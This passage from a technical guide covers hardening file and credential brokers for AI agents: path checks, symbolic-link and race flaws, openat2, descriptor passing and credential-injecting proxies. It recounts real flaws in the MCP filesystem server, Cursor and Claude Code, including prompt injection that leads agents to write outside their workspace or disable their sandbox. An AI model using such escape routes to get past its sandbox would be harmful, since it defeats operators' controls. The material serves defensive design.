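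### Parent segments and shared prefixes

The segment `..` means the parent directory. A broker that skipped normalization would accept /data/work/../payroll/salaries.csv because the text begins with /data/work. Normalization turns it into /data/payroll/salaries.csv, which fails the comparison. If requests arrive encoded, as in web addresses, the broker has to decode them before normalizing, since decoding afterward could introduce a `..`.

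Removing `..` by editing the text of a path can also produce a path to a different file. A symbolic link is a small file containing another path, which the kernel follows. If /data/work/shared is a symbolic link to /data/projects/common, the kernel resolves /data/work/shared/../plan.txt to /data/projects/plan.txt, but the edited path is /data/work/plan.txt. A broker that checks the edited path and then opens the original path has checked the wrong file.

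If the broker only checks that a path begins with the string /data/work, it will also admit /data/work-private/keys.txt. It should accept only /data/work itself and paths that begin with /data/work/, including the final slash.

The reference filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting language models to outside tools, had this fault until 2025. An operator starts the server with a list of allowed directories, and a model can read, write and list files in them. Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page by the security researcher Elad Beber, traces the fault to a test of whether the requested path "starts with" an allowed one. Beber allowed the server to use /private/tmp/allow_dir and asked the model Claude to list /private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials, and the server listed it. The flaw also allowed writing. It is CVE-2025-53110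 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes the cause as a "colliding path prefix".

### Symbolic links and the check that failed open

If an agent may open files under /data/work, a broker that checks only the text of the requested path will let it open /data/work/notes.txt, even if that name is a link to /data/payroll/salaries.csv. The broker can instead get the real path from the system, with every link followed, and check that.

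The MCP server did this too, but its error handling undid the check, which is the second flaw, CVE-2025-53109:

1. The server found the real path and raised an error if it lay outside the allowed directories.
2. The handler for that error also dealt with files that did not exist yet, a normal situation when a model creates a file.
3. In both cases, the handler checked the parent directory of the requested path. For a link, that is the directory holding the link, wherever the link leads.
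4. The parent directory was allowed, so the server opened the requested path and followed the link.

Beber used the flaw to read /etc/sudoers, the file that controls who may run commands as administrator. A user with few privileges had created the link, and the server was running for a privileged user. Beber also wrote through a link to a macOS settings file that starts programs at login, which let him run a program of his choice. The server never exceeded the rights of its own account, so Cymulate also recommends running such servers with as few privileges as possible. During the tests, Claude noticed that it had used a directory not on its list and suggested that this might be a "security vulnerability", but only after the access had happened.

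Beber reported both flaws on March 30, 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on May 1 and released the fix, version 2025.7.1, on July 1. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists the link flaw as affecting every version up to 0.6.2 and those from 2025.1.14 until the fix.

The handler is still unsafe if it falls back to the parent directory only when the file does not exist, because a link to a missing file produces the same error, and writing through the link then creates a file outside the allowed directory. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a fault of this kind in 2026. According to *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the editor resolved each path before writing but used the original path whenever resolution failed. An agent could cause the failure by linking to a missing file or by removing read permission along the path, and Cursor then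 wrote through the link without asking the user.

*DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes how injected text could lead the agent to overwrite the helper program that runs Cursor's sandbox, after which the agent's commands would run without a sandbox. Cursor first rejected the report because its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers. It reopened the case after an appeal and fixed the flaw in version 3.0, released on April 2.

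Version 3.0 also fixed a flaw that no path comparison could have caught. The sandbox let each command write to its working directory. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026), the agent could choose that directory, so it controlled both the boundary and the file name. The operator or the user must set the allowed directory, and a tool parameter must not be able to extend it.

### Approval prompts that name the wrong file

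Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had a flaw in 2026 that closely matches the formal account of a confused deputy. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability registry, reports that sandboxed commands could create a link pointing outside the workspace, which is the project folder open to the agent. The part of Claude Code that ran outside the sandbox later wrote through that link without asking the user. Neither the sandboxed commands nor the unsandboxed part could write outside the workspace alone, but together they could. An attacker normally needed a prompt injection to exploit the flaw, which was fixed in version 2.1.64.

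Asking the user for approval helps only if the request names the file that will actually be opened. Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports that all six coding assistants tested in 2026 followed links that led outside a project. In one test, a file called project_settings.json was a link to the list of keys that can be used to log in to the user's computer. Cursor and Google's Antigravity showed the link's name when they asked for approval, and Claude Code did so even after its model had recognized the true target. Amazon Q and Windsurf made the change before offering to undo it, and Augment didn't ask for approval.

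Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. By publication on July 8, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but announced no fix. Anthropic rejected the report it received, saying that the user had trusted the directory and approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. Wiz's argument is the better one for anyone building a mediator, because a person who approves a change to one file has not approved a change to another. Anthropic later said that a warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32, before the report, although Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected.

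Wiz advises developers to resolve links before showing the prompt and to write nothing until the user agrees. But the link can still change before the user answers. A broker can avoid this by opening the file first, without emptying it, and showing the user where it is. If the user agrees, the broker writes to the file it already has open.

### Special links under /proc

On Linux, the /proc directory presents information about running processes as files. Some entries are magic links, which resemble symbolic links. An ordinary symbolic link gives the kernel a new path to follow, but a magic link takes it directly to an object, regardless of the text a program sees when it reads the link. For instance, a file descriptor is a handle to an open file or directory, and the path /proc/812/fd/5 leads to whatever process 812 has open as file descriptor 5.

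The Linux manual's *openat2(2)* page warns that a magic link inside a container can lead to an object outside it. Brokers face a further risk because /proc/self refers to whichever process uses the path. If the agent creates a link in /data/work that leads to /proc/self/fd/5, a broker that follows the link reaches one of the broker's own open files, perhaps its log or a file of secrets. Rejecting paths that begin with /proc does not prevent this, because the path the agent requests begins with /data/work.

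### A change between the check and the open

Even a correct check describes the file tree only as it was when the check ran. Suppose the agent creates a harmless file named /data/work/june/salaries.csv and then asks for it.

| Moment | The broker | A process the agent started | Where /data/work/june leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the path | | An ordinary directory |
| 2 | Resolves all links and approves the path | | An ordinary directory |
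| 3 | | Renames june and puts a link to /data/payroll in its place | /data/payroll |
| 4 | Opens the approved path | | /data/payroll |
| 5 | Returns the real salaries | | /data/payroll |

Programmers call this a race between time of check and time of use. According to the Go Blog, a program that resolves links and then validates the result is open to this race. A library function that returns a checked path as a string has the same weakness. The Go library *filepath-securejoin* still offers such a function for older programs, but its documentation calls the interface "fundamentally unsafe" against an attacker who can change part of the path before the caller uses it.

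Checking twice only shortens the gap, and the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. O_NOFOLLOW makes the kernel refuse a link only if it is the last component of the path, and here the link is june, which comes earlier. The race requires someone who can change names in the allowed directory while the broker is working. An agent with no shell may still be able to do this through the broker, if the broker has a tool for renaming files and handles several requests at once.

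### Reading the path from the agent's memory

Some sandboxes intercept a program's system calls, its requests to the kernel, so the program can open files in the ordinary way and need not know about a broker. On Linux, the seccomp facility can pass these calls to a supervisor outside the sandbox:

1. The program asks to open a file and gives the address in its memory where the path is stored.
2. The kernel suspends the call and notifies the supervisor.
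3. The supervisor reads the path from the program's memory.
4. The supervisor either tells the kernel to continue the call or performs the operation itself and returns the result.

Continuing the call creates a new race, because the kernel reads the path from memory again and another thread of the program may have replaced it since the supervisor read it. The Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* page therefore states that supervisors must not use the mechanism to make security decisions. A supervisor may safely continue a call only if something else would stop a harmful version of it. The continued call runs with the program's own rights, so the race matters most when the supervisor's approval was the only restriction on the program.

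If the supervisor performs the operation itself, it can copy the path once, then check and use that copy. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox for agent code that does this with network addresses. After copying the path from the program's memory, but before using it, the supervisor must also confirm that the call is still pending. A signal may have interrupted the call, and the program may then have reused that memory.

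A private copy protects the text of the path but not the directories it names, so june can still be replaced with a link before the supervisor opens the file. The supervisor also has to start from the right directory. Sample code in the Linux manual uses the number of the program's directory descriptor in the supervisor's own call to open the file. But each process has its own descriptor numbers, so with a relative path, the program could choose which of the supervisor's own directories it starts from. The supervisor should first obtain a duplicate of the program's descriptor, as *Sandlock* does for network sockets.

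Recent agent sandboxes mostly leave file path checks to the kernel. *Sandlock* uses Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process restrict its own later access to files. *Airlock* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in OpenShell, Nvidia's runtime for agents, where a small process intercepts every network socket call but Landlock limits which file paths the agent can access. This works well for files the agent may open with its own rights, but a broker is still necessary for files that only the broker can open.

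### Opening beneath a directory with openat2

Since version 5.6, Linux has had a system call, openat2, that checks the path while opening it. The broker opens /data/work once, when it starts, and keeps the descriptor as work_fd. For each request, it passes the kernel this descriptor, a path relative to it, and flags that limit how the kernel may follow the path:

```c
struct open_how how = {
    .flags   = O_RDONLY | O_CLOEXEC,
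    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS,
};
int fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, work_fd, path, &how, sizeof how);
```

The kernel applies the limits to each component as it resolves the path, which leaves no gap between checking the path and opening the file. If june is replaced with a link to /data/payroll, the broker gets either the file from the original directory or an error. If the open succeeds, the broker does all its reading and writing through the new descriptor. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* explains that this is safe because the descriptor keeps referring to the same file, whatever happens to the path.

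Mistakes in handling the path text also become much less serious, because the agent's text can now only select among files under a directory that the broker chose beforehand. Models often send absolute paths, which RESOLVE_BENEATH rejects, so the broker has to remove /data/work from the front. If it does this carelessly to /data/work-private/keys.txt, it gets "-private/keys.txt". The kernel looks for that inside /data/work and probably finds nothing.

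| Flag | What it guarantees | What it breaks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESOLVE_BENEATH | The kernel never leaves the starting directory | Absolute paths and absolute links, even those leading back inside | EXDEV or EAGAIN |
| RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | The kernel treats the starting directory as the root, / | Links to system files, which now lead to places inside the directory | Often ENOENT (no such file), sometimes EXDEV or EAGAIN |
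| RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS | The kernel follows no links anywhere in the path, magic links included | Every path that contains a link | ELOOP |
| RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS | The kernel follows no magic links | Deliberate use of links such as /proc/812/fd/5 | ELOOP |

The first two flags currently also block magic links, but according to the Linux manual this may change, so programs should set RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS explicitly.

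RESOLVE_BENEATH is the best default for a project directory. A link called current still works if it contains the relative path releases/12. If it contains the absolute path /data/work/releases/12, the open fails, even though the target is allowed. Python projects often contain a link to the system's Python program, and the broker will refuse to open that too.

RESOLVE_IN_ROOT suits a directory that holds a complete system, such as an unpacked container image, where a link to /etc/hosts should lead to the image's own copy. In an ordinary project, a request for /etc/hosts would return /data/work/etc/hosts, which the agent may have written and other software might mistake for the real system file. RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS is the easiest flag to reason about and works for a folder of uploads where nobody needs links. The Linux manual warns that using it everywhere would cause needless errors because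 links are so common.

None of these flags checks whether the agent is entitled to a particular file under /data/work. If the broker keeps its log there, the flags won't stop the agent from opening it through the broker. A hard link, which is a second name for the same file, also defeats every check on paths, because both names are equally valid. Hard links can't cross filesystems, so putting /data/work on its own filesystem prevents them from reaching the payroll. The agent could also reach another filesystem mounted inside /data/work, unless the broker adds RESOLVE_NO_XDEV, which stops the kernel from crossing into it.

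The openat2 call only opens files, so the broker needs another call to delete or rename them. It can open the parent directory with openat2, check that the entry's name contains no slash and is not `..`, and then delete or rename the entry within that directory.

### Errors, older kernels and other systems

The standard messages for these errors can mislead an operator into suspecting a fault in the disk or the machine. EXDEV usually appears in logs as "Invalid cross-device link", ELOOP as "Too many levels of symbolic links" and EAGAIN as "Resource temporarily unavailable". A useful log entry includes the error's name, the path as the agent sent it, the starting directory, the flags and the agent run. The broker should escape any line breaks in the path, because the agent could use them to forge log entries.

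A single EXDEV most likely comes from an absolute link or a mistaken path. With RESOLVE_BENEATH or RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, EAGAIN means the kernel could not be sure a `..` stayed inside the directory, perhaps because something was changing. An ordinary program that renames directories can cause this. The broker can retry a few times with the same flags and then refuse. A long series of these errors for one path is worth investigating.

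On a kernel older than 5.6, openat2 fails with ENOSYS ("Function not implemented"). Falling back to an ordinary open would repeat Cursor's mistake. The broker should either refuse to start or use a library that opens the path one component at a time, each relative to the descriptor of the previous one. Go has offered this since version 1.24 as os.Root.

Such libraries can have faults. In 2026, Go fixed a bug in os.Root that could let a program reach a directory outside the root if a path ended in a slash. The code opened each name with an instruction not to follow links, but the final slash made the system follow the link anyway. Where openat2 is available, the builder can use it instead of opening each name separately.

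FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent of RESOLVE_BENEATH called O_RESOLVE_BENEATH, which replaced an earlier option, O_BENEATH, that a bug had made insecure. Other modern Unix systems, and Windows through a different call, can open a file relative to a directory handle. According to a proposal for Go, the plain Unix version accepts absolute paths, `..` and links that lead outside the directory, so a broker there needs an additional library to keep paths inside it. On Windows, a mapped drive such as Y: and its network address can refer to the same folder, so a broker that compares paths as text will refuse legitimate requests if they use one name and its list has only the other.

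## Passing open file descriptors instead of path names

A broker can use openat2 to keep an agent's requests inside one directory, but the agent still sends a path as text, and the broker opens the file with its own rights. Unix also lets one process send another an open file descriptor, so the receiver doesn't have to look up a name.

When a program opens a file, the kernel creates a record of which file it is, whether the program may read or write it, and the current position in it. The program receives a file descriptor, a small number that refers to this record. Each process has its own table of these numbers, so descriptor 5 might refer to a log file in one process and a network connection in another.

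A process shares the open file by sending a message over a Unix domain socket, which connects processes on the same machine. It attaches the descriptor to the message in a field of type SCM_RIGHTS. The kernel then adds an entry to the receiver's table that refers to the same record. According to Arch Linux's *UNIX(7)*, this is equivalent to duplicating the descriptor into the other process, usually under a different number. One message can carry up to 253 descriptors.

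A descriptor is therefore close to a capability. It identifies a file and carries permission to use it, and a process can't get one by guessing a number. A mediator loses this protection if it reads the number from the text of a message. If the agent writes "send the output to descriptor 5" and the mediator looks up 5 in its own table, the agent has chosen one of the mediator's files. The mediator should use only the descriptors that the kernel delivered with the message. It should also reject the message if the kernel reports that some descriptors did not fit in the receiving buffer, because the ones that arrived may no longer match their arguments.

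### Sending a descriptor and getting one back

Descriptors can travel in either direction between a requester and a mediator, but only one direction removes the confused deputy.

| | The requester sends a descriptor | The broker returns a descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| What the request contains | An open file | A path, as text |
| Whose rights opened the file | The requester's | The broker's |
| Can the request name a file the requester has no right to? | No | Yes, and the broker has to refuse it |
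| Can someone redirect later reads and writes by changing a link? | No | No |

In Hardy's billing-file case, a launcher with only the user's rights would open the debugging file and pass the descriptor to the compiler. If the user named BILL, the launcher would fail to open it. The compiler would never receive a file name, so it couldn't use its own licence to open the file the user named.

The web browser Chromium has a broker on Linux that works in the other direction. In the source code, which Chromium (2014) publishes, opening a file takes four steps:

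1. A sandboxed process sends the broker a path and the kind of access it wants, and attaches a descriptor for the reply.
2. The broker compares the path with a list of permitted files and directories.
3. The broker opens the file with its own rights.
4. The broker sends back the open descriptor.

The sandboxed process can then read the file without further help, and nobody can redirect the read by swapping a directory for a link. But in the second and third steps, the broker still checks the path as text and then opens it, with the usual weaknesses of that approach. The check avoids some common mistakes. It rejects any path with a `..` segment and requires every directory on the list to end in a slash, which prevents the shared-prefix fault. The broker also replaces `/proc/self` with the sandboxed process's own entry.

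It does not handle symbolic links. Chromium's developers warn in a code comment that an attacker who could turn a folder under a permitted directory into a link would have access to the entire filesystem. The system therefore has to ensure that attackers cannot create links there. That condition is reasonable for a fixed list of system files, but not for a project directory where an agent keeps creating files.

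Since Linux 5.9, a supervisor that intercepts a program's system calls through seccomp can also open a file and place the descriptor in the suspended program's table. The program needs no changes, because the result is the same as if its own call had succeeded. But the supervisor has used its own rights to open a path the program supplied, so it must still decide whether the program was entitled to that file.

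### What a sealed agent needs at the start

An agent with no disk access can't follow Hardy's remedy by itself, because it can't open a file to get a descriptor to send. If it asks a broker with wide rights to open the file, the broker is again acting on a path name supplied by the agent.

The supervisor that starts the agent can avoid this circularity by opening one or more directories and passing their descriptors to the agent before the run begins. The agent can then name only files beneath those directories. *Dot Dot Considered Harmful* describes the same approach in Google's Fuchsia operating system, where the program that launches a process can limit it to one private directory by passing it a handle to that directory and nothing else. This works because Fuchsia refuses `..`. Otherwise, as an earlier version of the document explains, a process could request `..` and "upgrade" its handle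 to one for the parent directory.

Linux's ordinary openat call has no such rule, according to the document on *path resolution* for WASI, a system interface for sandboxed programs. The stricter openat2 flags help only if the caller sets them, and hostile code in the sandbox would leave them out. A supervisor on Linux therefore has two reasonable choices. It can restrict the agent's process so that no path leads out of the directory, or it can give the descriptor to a small trusted process that opens files for that one run.

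To see how the billing-file case works with a trusted opener, suppose an agent uses a compile service that runs outside the agent's sandbox and keeps the files STAT and BILL in /sysx.

1. The supervisor opens /data/work/june and passes the descriptor to the opener, which serves only this run and has no access to other directories.
2. The agent asks the opener to have main.f compiled, with debugging output in debug.txt.
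3. The opener uses openat2 to open main.f for reading and debug.txt for writing, both beneath june, and sends the two descriptors to the compile service.
4. The service reads the source and writes the debugging output through the descriptors it received. It writes its statistics through a separate descriptor for STAT, which it opened when it started.

Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent ask for debugging output in /sysx/BILL. The opener's call fails because the path is absolute, and a path with enough `..` segments to reach /sysx fails too. If the agent asks for plain "BILL", the opener creates a new file of that name in june, and the billing records are safe. STAT is equally safe, as Hardy required. The compile service has no rule about either file, and a programmer who later adds another sensitive file to /sysx doesn't have to write one.

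If the agent can ask the supervisor for more directories by name during the run, the supervisor becomes the deputy, just as the launcher would if it returned a refund capability for any payment number.

The compile service should also confirm that a descriptor it receives refers to an ordinary file before it starts, because the descriptor may refer to a pipe that nobody is reading, and writing to that could hang the service. The sender may keep a copy of the descriptor, which shares the current position in the file, and could move that position while the service is writing. The service can avoid this problem by writing at explicit positions.

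### Capsicum, WASI and the document portal

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to the FreeBSD operating system by extending file descriptors. After a program calls cap_enter, it and any process it starts permanently lose the ability to use system-wide names, including file paths and process numbers. The program can still use the descriptors it holds and open files beneath any directory whose descriptor it holds. With a descriptor for /lib, for instance, it can open libc.so.7 but not ../etc/passwd or /etc/passwd.

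The 2010 version rejected every path containing `..`, even one that would have stayed inside the directory. The designers had found that if the system checked for `..` only at the top of the tree, two cooperating sandboxes, or one sandbox with two directory descriptors, could keep rearranging the tree during a lookup until the check passed and the process escaped.

Capsicum also limits what a process can do with a descriptor. In ordinary Unix, a process with a read-only descriptor can still try to change the file's permissions through it. Capsicum wraps the descriptor with a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60, and a process can derive a new wrapper only with the same operations or fewer. The compile service's debugging descriptor could therefore allow only writing.

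Watson and colleagues needed to change only two lines to sandbox tcpdump, an existing network monitoring tool, because it opens everything it needs at the start. But the tool still had full access to the user's terminal, including key presses, until they restricted those descriptors too. Its lookups of internet names also stopped working, because a library tried to open a configuration file after the sandbox was in place. Agent tools that load files on demand are likely to fail in the same way.

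In a modified version of the compression program gzip, a part with the user's rights opens the files and sends the input and output descriptors to a sandboxed part that compresses the data. The opener and the compile service divide their work in the same way. The change added 409 lines to gzip, about 16% of its source code.

WASI applies the idea to WebAssembly, a portable format for programs that run inside a host program. WASI's *Security* page states that a program starts with no ambient authority. In the first version, the host gives the program descriptors for directories it has already opened, called preopens, and the program can't request one for any other directory. The WASI filesystem documentation credits Capsicum as one source of the design. The first version also attached a list of permitted operations to each descriptor, but the designers later dropped the list because it matched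 nothing in Unix or Windows and caused confusion. The runtime can still impose a coarser limit. Wasmtime, for example, marks each preopened directory as read-only or read-write.

These guarantees hold only if the runtime resolves paths correctly. Wasmer's *Symlink bypasses filesystem sandbox* (2024) reports that a program in the Wasmer runtime could follow a link out of a preopened directory if it asked for permission to create and write the file. *Implement proper path resolution* (ncruces, 2024) reports that another runtime, wazero, did not properly sandbox file operations, as its documentation warned. A builder who relies on preopens should test the chosen runtime with links that lead outside the preopened directory.

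In all these designs, someone has to decide in advance which directories a program will need. Watson and colleagues found capability passing most valuable where users make that decision through their actions, such as by picking a file in a dialog that runs with their full rights and gives the application only that file. Security researchers call such a dialog a powerbox.

In Flatpak, a system for distributing sandboxed Linux desktop applications, an application requests a file dialog that runs outside the sandbox. When the user picks a file, a service called the document portal gives the application a path to it in a filesystem that the portal controls, and records which application may use it. A program that adds a file to the portal must supply an open descriptor rather than a path, because the descriptor proves that the program has access to the file. An agent could obtain extra files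 during a task in the same way, provided that the user sees the real file in the dialog and makes the choice.

### Agent sandboxes that pass descriptors

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a substitute kernel between a program and the real one. The substitute intercepts the program's system calls and handles them in an ordinary process. It used to depend on a separate file broker, called the gofer, for every open. According to Google Cloud, the gofer checked and performed each open, after which gVisor could read and write the file directly.

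In 2023, gVisor changed its default to a mode called directfs. gVisor (2023) describes how it starts:

1. The gofer builds a view of the filesystem that contains only the container's own files.
2. The sandbox process moves into an empty root directory, so ordinary paths lead nowhere.
3. The gofer sends the sandbox a descriptor for each part of the container's filesystem, using SCM_RIGHTS.
4. The sandbox opens files relative to those descriptors, without asking the gofer.

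The program inside the sandbox still uses ordinary paths, which gVisor's substitute kernel translates into operations on the descriptors, so an agent's compiler or test suite needs no changes. A system-call filter also requires every open to refuse a symbolic link as the last component of the path, and the sandbox cannot access /proc or any directory descriptor from the wider machine.

Several agent systems run on gVisor. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, report millions of sandboxes a day for training agents, but do not say which filesystem mode they use. Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard* uses gVisor to run code that models write during training, and gVisor (2026) gives instructions for running three agents together, each in its own sandbox. With the default setting, all of these sandboxes would start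 with file descriptors from the gofer.

An operator can turn directfs off. According to gVisor's current documentation, *Filesystem*, this gives the sandbox stricter filters and fewer privileges but reduces speed somewhat. Dangerzone, a program that converts suspicious documents into safe ones, turned directfs off in September 2024. Perot (2024) explained that speed mattered little there and that the conversion process should not be able to open any files. The project had to reverse the change in October because it caused a failure on Tails, a privacy-focused Linux system.

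### Measured overheads

The published measurements suggest that descriptors add little to each operation and can save a great deal compared with asking a broker every time.

| System | What the developers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | Using a wrapped descriptor instead of a plain one | About 0.06 microseconds more per call |
| Capsicum | Wrapping a descriptor instead of just duplicating it | 1.6 microseconds instead of 1.06 |
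| Capsicum | Creating a new sandbox, exchanging one message and closing it | About 1.5 milliseconds |
| Capsicum | Running gzip in a sandbox | 2.37 milliseconds more per run |
| gVisor | Looking up a file's details with directfs instead of the gofer | More than twice as fast |
| gVisor | Running realistic workloads with directfs instead of the gofer | 12% less time |

The Capsicum figures come from a 1.86 GHz machine in 2010, so the proportions are more useful than the absolute times. Wrapping a descriptor made a 10,000-byte read 4.4% slower, and the slowdown from sandboxing gzip became hard to notice once files reached about half a megabyte. Creating a new sandbox for every tool call would take far longer than using the descriptors, but even a few milliseconds is short compared with the time a language model usually takes to choose its next action.

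Compatibility can be a bigger problem than speed. Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 programming tasks in gVisor and in ordinary containers. After fixes, 86.91% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. The comparison tests the whole sandbox, not just descriptor passing, but it shows that ordinary development tools can run behind such a boundary.

### Permissions that outlast or exceed the grant

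The kernel checks a file's permissions when a process opens it, and the open descriptor keeps working even if those permissions change later. If an operator withdraws the agent's access to a report, the agent can still read it through a descriptor opened earlier. Deleting the report doesn't prevent this, because deletion removes the name but leaves the open file in place. To cut off access, the operator has to end every process that holds the descriptor. If immediate revocation matters more than speed, it is better to use a broker that performs each read and write itself, because it can check the current policy every time.

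Directory descriptors on Linux also carry less permission than the theory suggests. The descriptor determines where a lookup starts, but the kernel uses the calling process's identity and privileges to decide whether to open a file beneath it. For directfs, gVisor's developers therefore had to give the sandbox the gofer's power to override file permissions so that it could perform the same operations as the gofer. A process can also create files through a directory descriptor that a supervisor opened for reading, if the process has permission to write there. A supervisor that wants a read-only directory should mount it read-only.

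A process can sometimes also use a single file's descriptor to get more access than the descriptor grants. Suppose the supervisor opens a report for reading and passes it to the agent as descriptor 7. The agent then reopens the report for writing through /proc/self/fd/7. The kernel treats this as a new request and checks the file's permissions against the agent's user account. If that account may write to the file, the agent gets a writable descriptor, even though it could not have reached the report by its path. Reopening files this way is a normal technique, and gVisor's *package fsgofer* documentation shows the gofer using it. A supervisor can prevent the agent from gaining write access this way by hiding /proc from it, as gVisor does, or by running it under an account with no write permission on the file.

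### Keeping names for logs and for the model

A log entry that records only a write to descriptor 9 is of little use the next day, when the number may no longer identify the file. The opener should record the run, the starting directory, the path as the agent wrote it, the access it granted and the file's inode number. Linux can report the current path of an open descriptor, but that path may have changed since the file was opened. Watson and colleagues also acknowledge that when a program's code decides which descriptors to pass, auditors no longer have a separate policy to read. On FreeBSD, an operator can at least list the descriptors each running process holds and what each one allows.

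The model also needs names. The WASI design principles say that a program should not be able to get a handle merely by supplying a string, but an agent's harness, the ordinary code around the model, has to allow something close to that. The harness should look up the string only among the current run's grants, as with the numbered refund capabilities.

The lookup can still find the wrong file. A Wasmtime issue from June 2026, *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence*, describes a host that gives a program one directory as / and another as /lib. If the first directory has its own lib folder, opening /lib/marker.txt returns the file from the second directory, but opening / and then lib/marker.txt returns a different file from the first. An operator might think the second directory had replaced that folder, but the program can still reach both.

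The program had permission to access both files, so this isn't a sandbox escape. In an agent system, however, the ambiguity could make an approval prompt or a log show one file while the agent changes another. The issue proposes that Wasmtime warn about overlapping names or reject them. A harness can avoid the ambiguity by giving each directory a separate label, such as "source" or "reports", and having the model supply the label and the path within that directory as two arguments.

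## Keeping secrets out of the agent's context with a credential-injecting proxy

A file descriptor lets an agent use a file without having the rights needed to open it. Most web services have no equivalent and accept any request that contains the right key, whoever sends it. If an operator puts the key in the agent's context (the text the model reads), copies of the key spread. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists conversation histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages among the places where a pasted key can end up.

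A credential-injecting proxy is a mediator that adds the real key to the agent's request after the request leaves the sandbox. The agent usually holds a placeholder instead of the key.

### One request through Docker's proxy

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in its own small virtual machine, with a proxy outside it on the user's computer. Suppose Maya's support agent runs there and opens an issue in the shop's checkout repository on GitHub. Maya has stored a GitHub token in her computer's keychain. Docker's *Architecture* and Docker's *Manage credentials* describe how such a request travels:

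1. The agent runs GitHub's command-line tool. The tool reads its token from an environment variable, finds the placeholder `proxy-managed`, and puts that in the request's Authorization header.
2. The sandbox's settings direct the request to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks that the network policy allows api.github.com.
4. The proxy ends the encrypted connection with a certificate of its own, so it can read the request.
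5. It matches api.github.com to the stored GitHub token and writes the token over the placeholder.
6. It opens a second encrypted connection to GitHub, forwards the request and returns the reply.

The virtual machine never contains the token. If a prompt injection makes the agent print all its environment variables, the output shows only `proxy-managed`.

HTTPS encrypts headers all the way to the server, so the proxy has to terminate the client's encrypted connection itself to add a credential. A client accepts a certificate for api.github.com only if a certificate authority it trusts has signed it, so it would normally reject the proxy's certificate. Docker's *Network policies*, which covers an earlier release, explains that the sandbox trusts the proxy's own certificate authority. That release intercepted HTTPS traffic by default. varlock's *Docker Sandboxes*, a guide from the maker of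 a competing proxy, reports that Docker's proxy now intercepts only connections to hosts that receive a credential.

A proxy that intercepts traffic must protect its certificate authority's private key, because anyone who has it can impersonate websites to the sandbox. fnox's *Credential proxy*, the manual for a command-line secrets tool, describes creating a temporary authority for each session and keeping its key only in memory. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) restricts each virtual machine's authority to the hosts that have a secret. The proxy must also verify the real server's certificate, since the client no longer receives it. Otherwise, the proxy could send the credential to an impostor.

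Some programs don't work with interception. A program that pins a certificate accepts only one certificate or key, so it rejects the proxy's. Docker's earlier release could let such traffic through unread, but then the proxy couldn't add a credential. Other programs ignore the proxy settings. When fnox's developers removed those settings from a Node program, the real server received the placeholder. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a second, transparent proxy that applies the network policy to such programs but doesn't inject credentials. In each case the key stays safe, but the agent loses access to the service.

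An operator can avoid interception by giving the client the proxy's own address. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system in which the agent sends model requests to localhost:8443, where a neighbouring container adds the key and forwards them to Anthropic. This is simpler than interception, but it works only for clients whose server address the operator can change.

### Overwriting a header or replacing the placeholder

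For services on its built-in list, Docker's proxy overwrites a fixed header, so the agent's text doesn't affect where the token goes, and the placeholder can have any value. But someone has to describe each provider's requirements in advance. Kenney and colleagues configured one key for the Authorization header when the provider required it in the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. The provider rejected the call, so the tool failed, but the error didn't reveal any secrets.

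Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a version with no placeholder, in which the sandbox sends a plain request and code outside the sandbox attaches the credential. Every program in the sandbox then has ambient authority over the service, because any request to the right host gets the credential.

If the proxy instead replaces a placeholder, the placeholder in the request determines which credential the proxy uses. One agent could then hold two placeholders for the same host, one for a read-only token and one for a token that can write. But replacing a placeholder wherever it appears in a request can expose the credential. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* said the proxy did this for custom secrets, which cover services outside the built-in list. This suited services that expect a key in the request body. But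 suppose Maya had set up her GitHub token as a custom secret, and an injected instruction made the agent include the placeholder in an issue's text. The proxy would have swapped in the real token, and GitHub would have shown it to everyone who could read the issue.

Docker now replaces a custom secret's placeholder only in particular headers, which the user can name, and not in the body. This is the best default for a builder. fnox allows one header or one query parameter per rule. Gondolin, another agent sandbox, allows any header by default and the query string as an option, but never the body, according to its *Secrets Handling* documentation. In Basic authentication, the client encodes the user name and password together in base64, which hides the placeholder, so Gondolin decodes the header, replaces the placeholder and encodes the result again.

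### Choosing the placeholder

A fixed value such as `proxy-managed` is enough when the proxy overwrites a header. A proxy that replaces placeholders needs a different string for each secret, chosen so that it will not appear by accident.

microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* makes a case for readable names such as `$MSB_OPENAI_API_KEY`. Anyone reading a log can tell which key the program meant to use, and test output stays the same from run to run. However, a stranger who receives the placeholder learns which credentials the agent has. fnox and Gondolin generate random values instead. Ghosh combines the two, using the secret's name followed by 32 hexadecimal digits, which is easy to recognize and practically impossible to guess.

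Some client programs check a key's format before they send it, so fnox lets the user choose a placeholder that begins with `ghp_`, as GitHub's tokens do.

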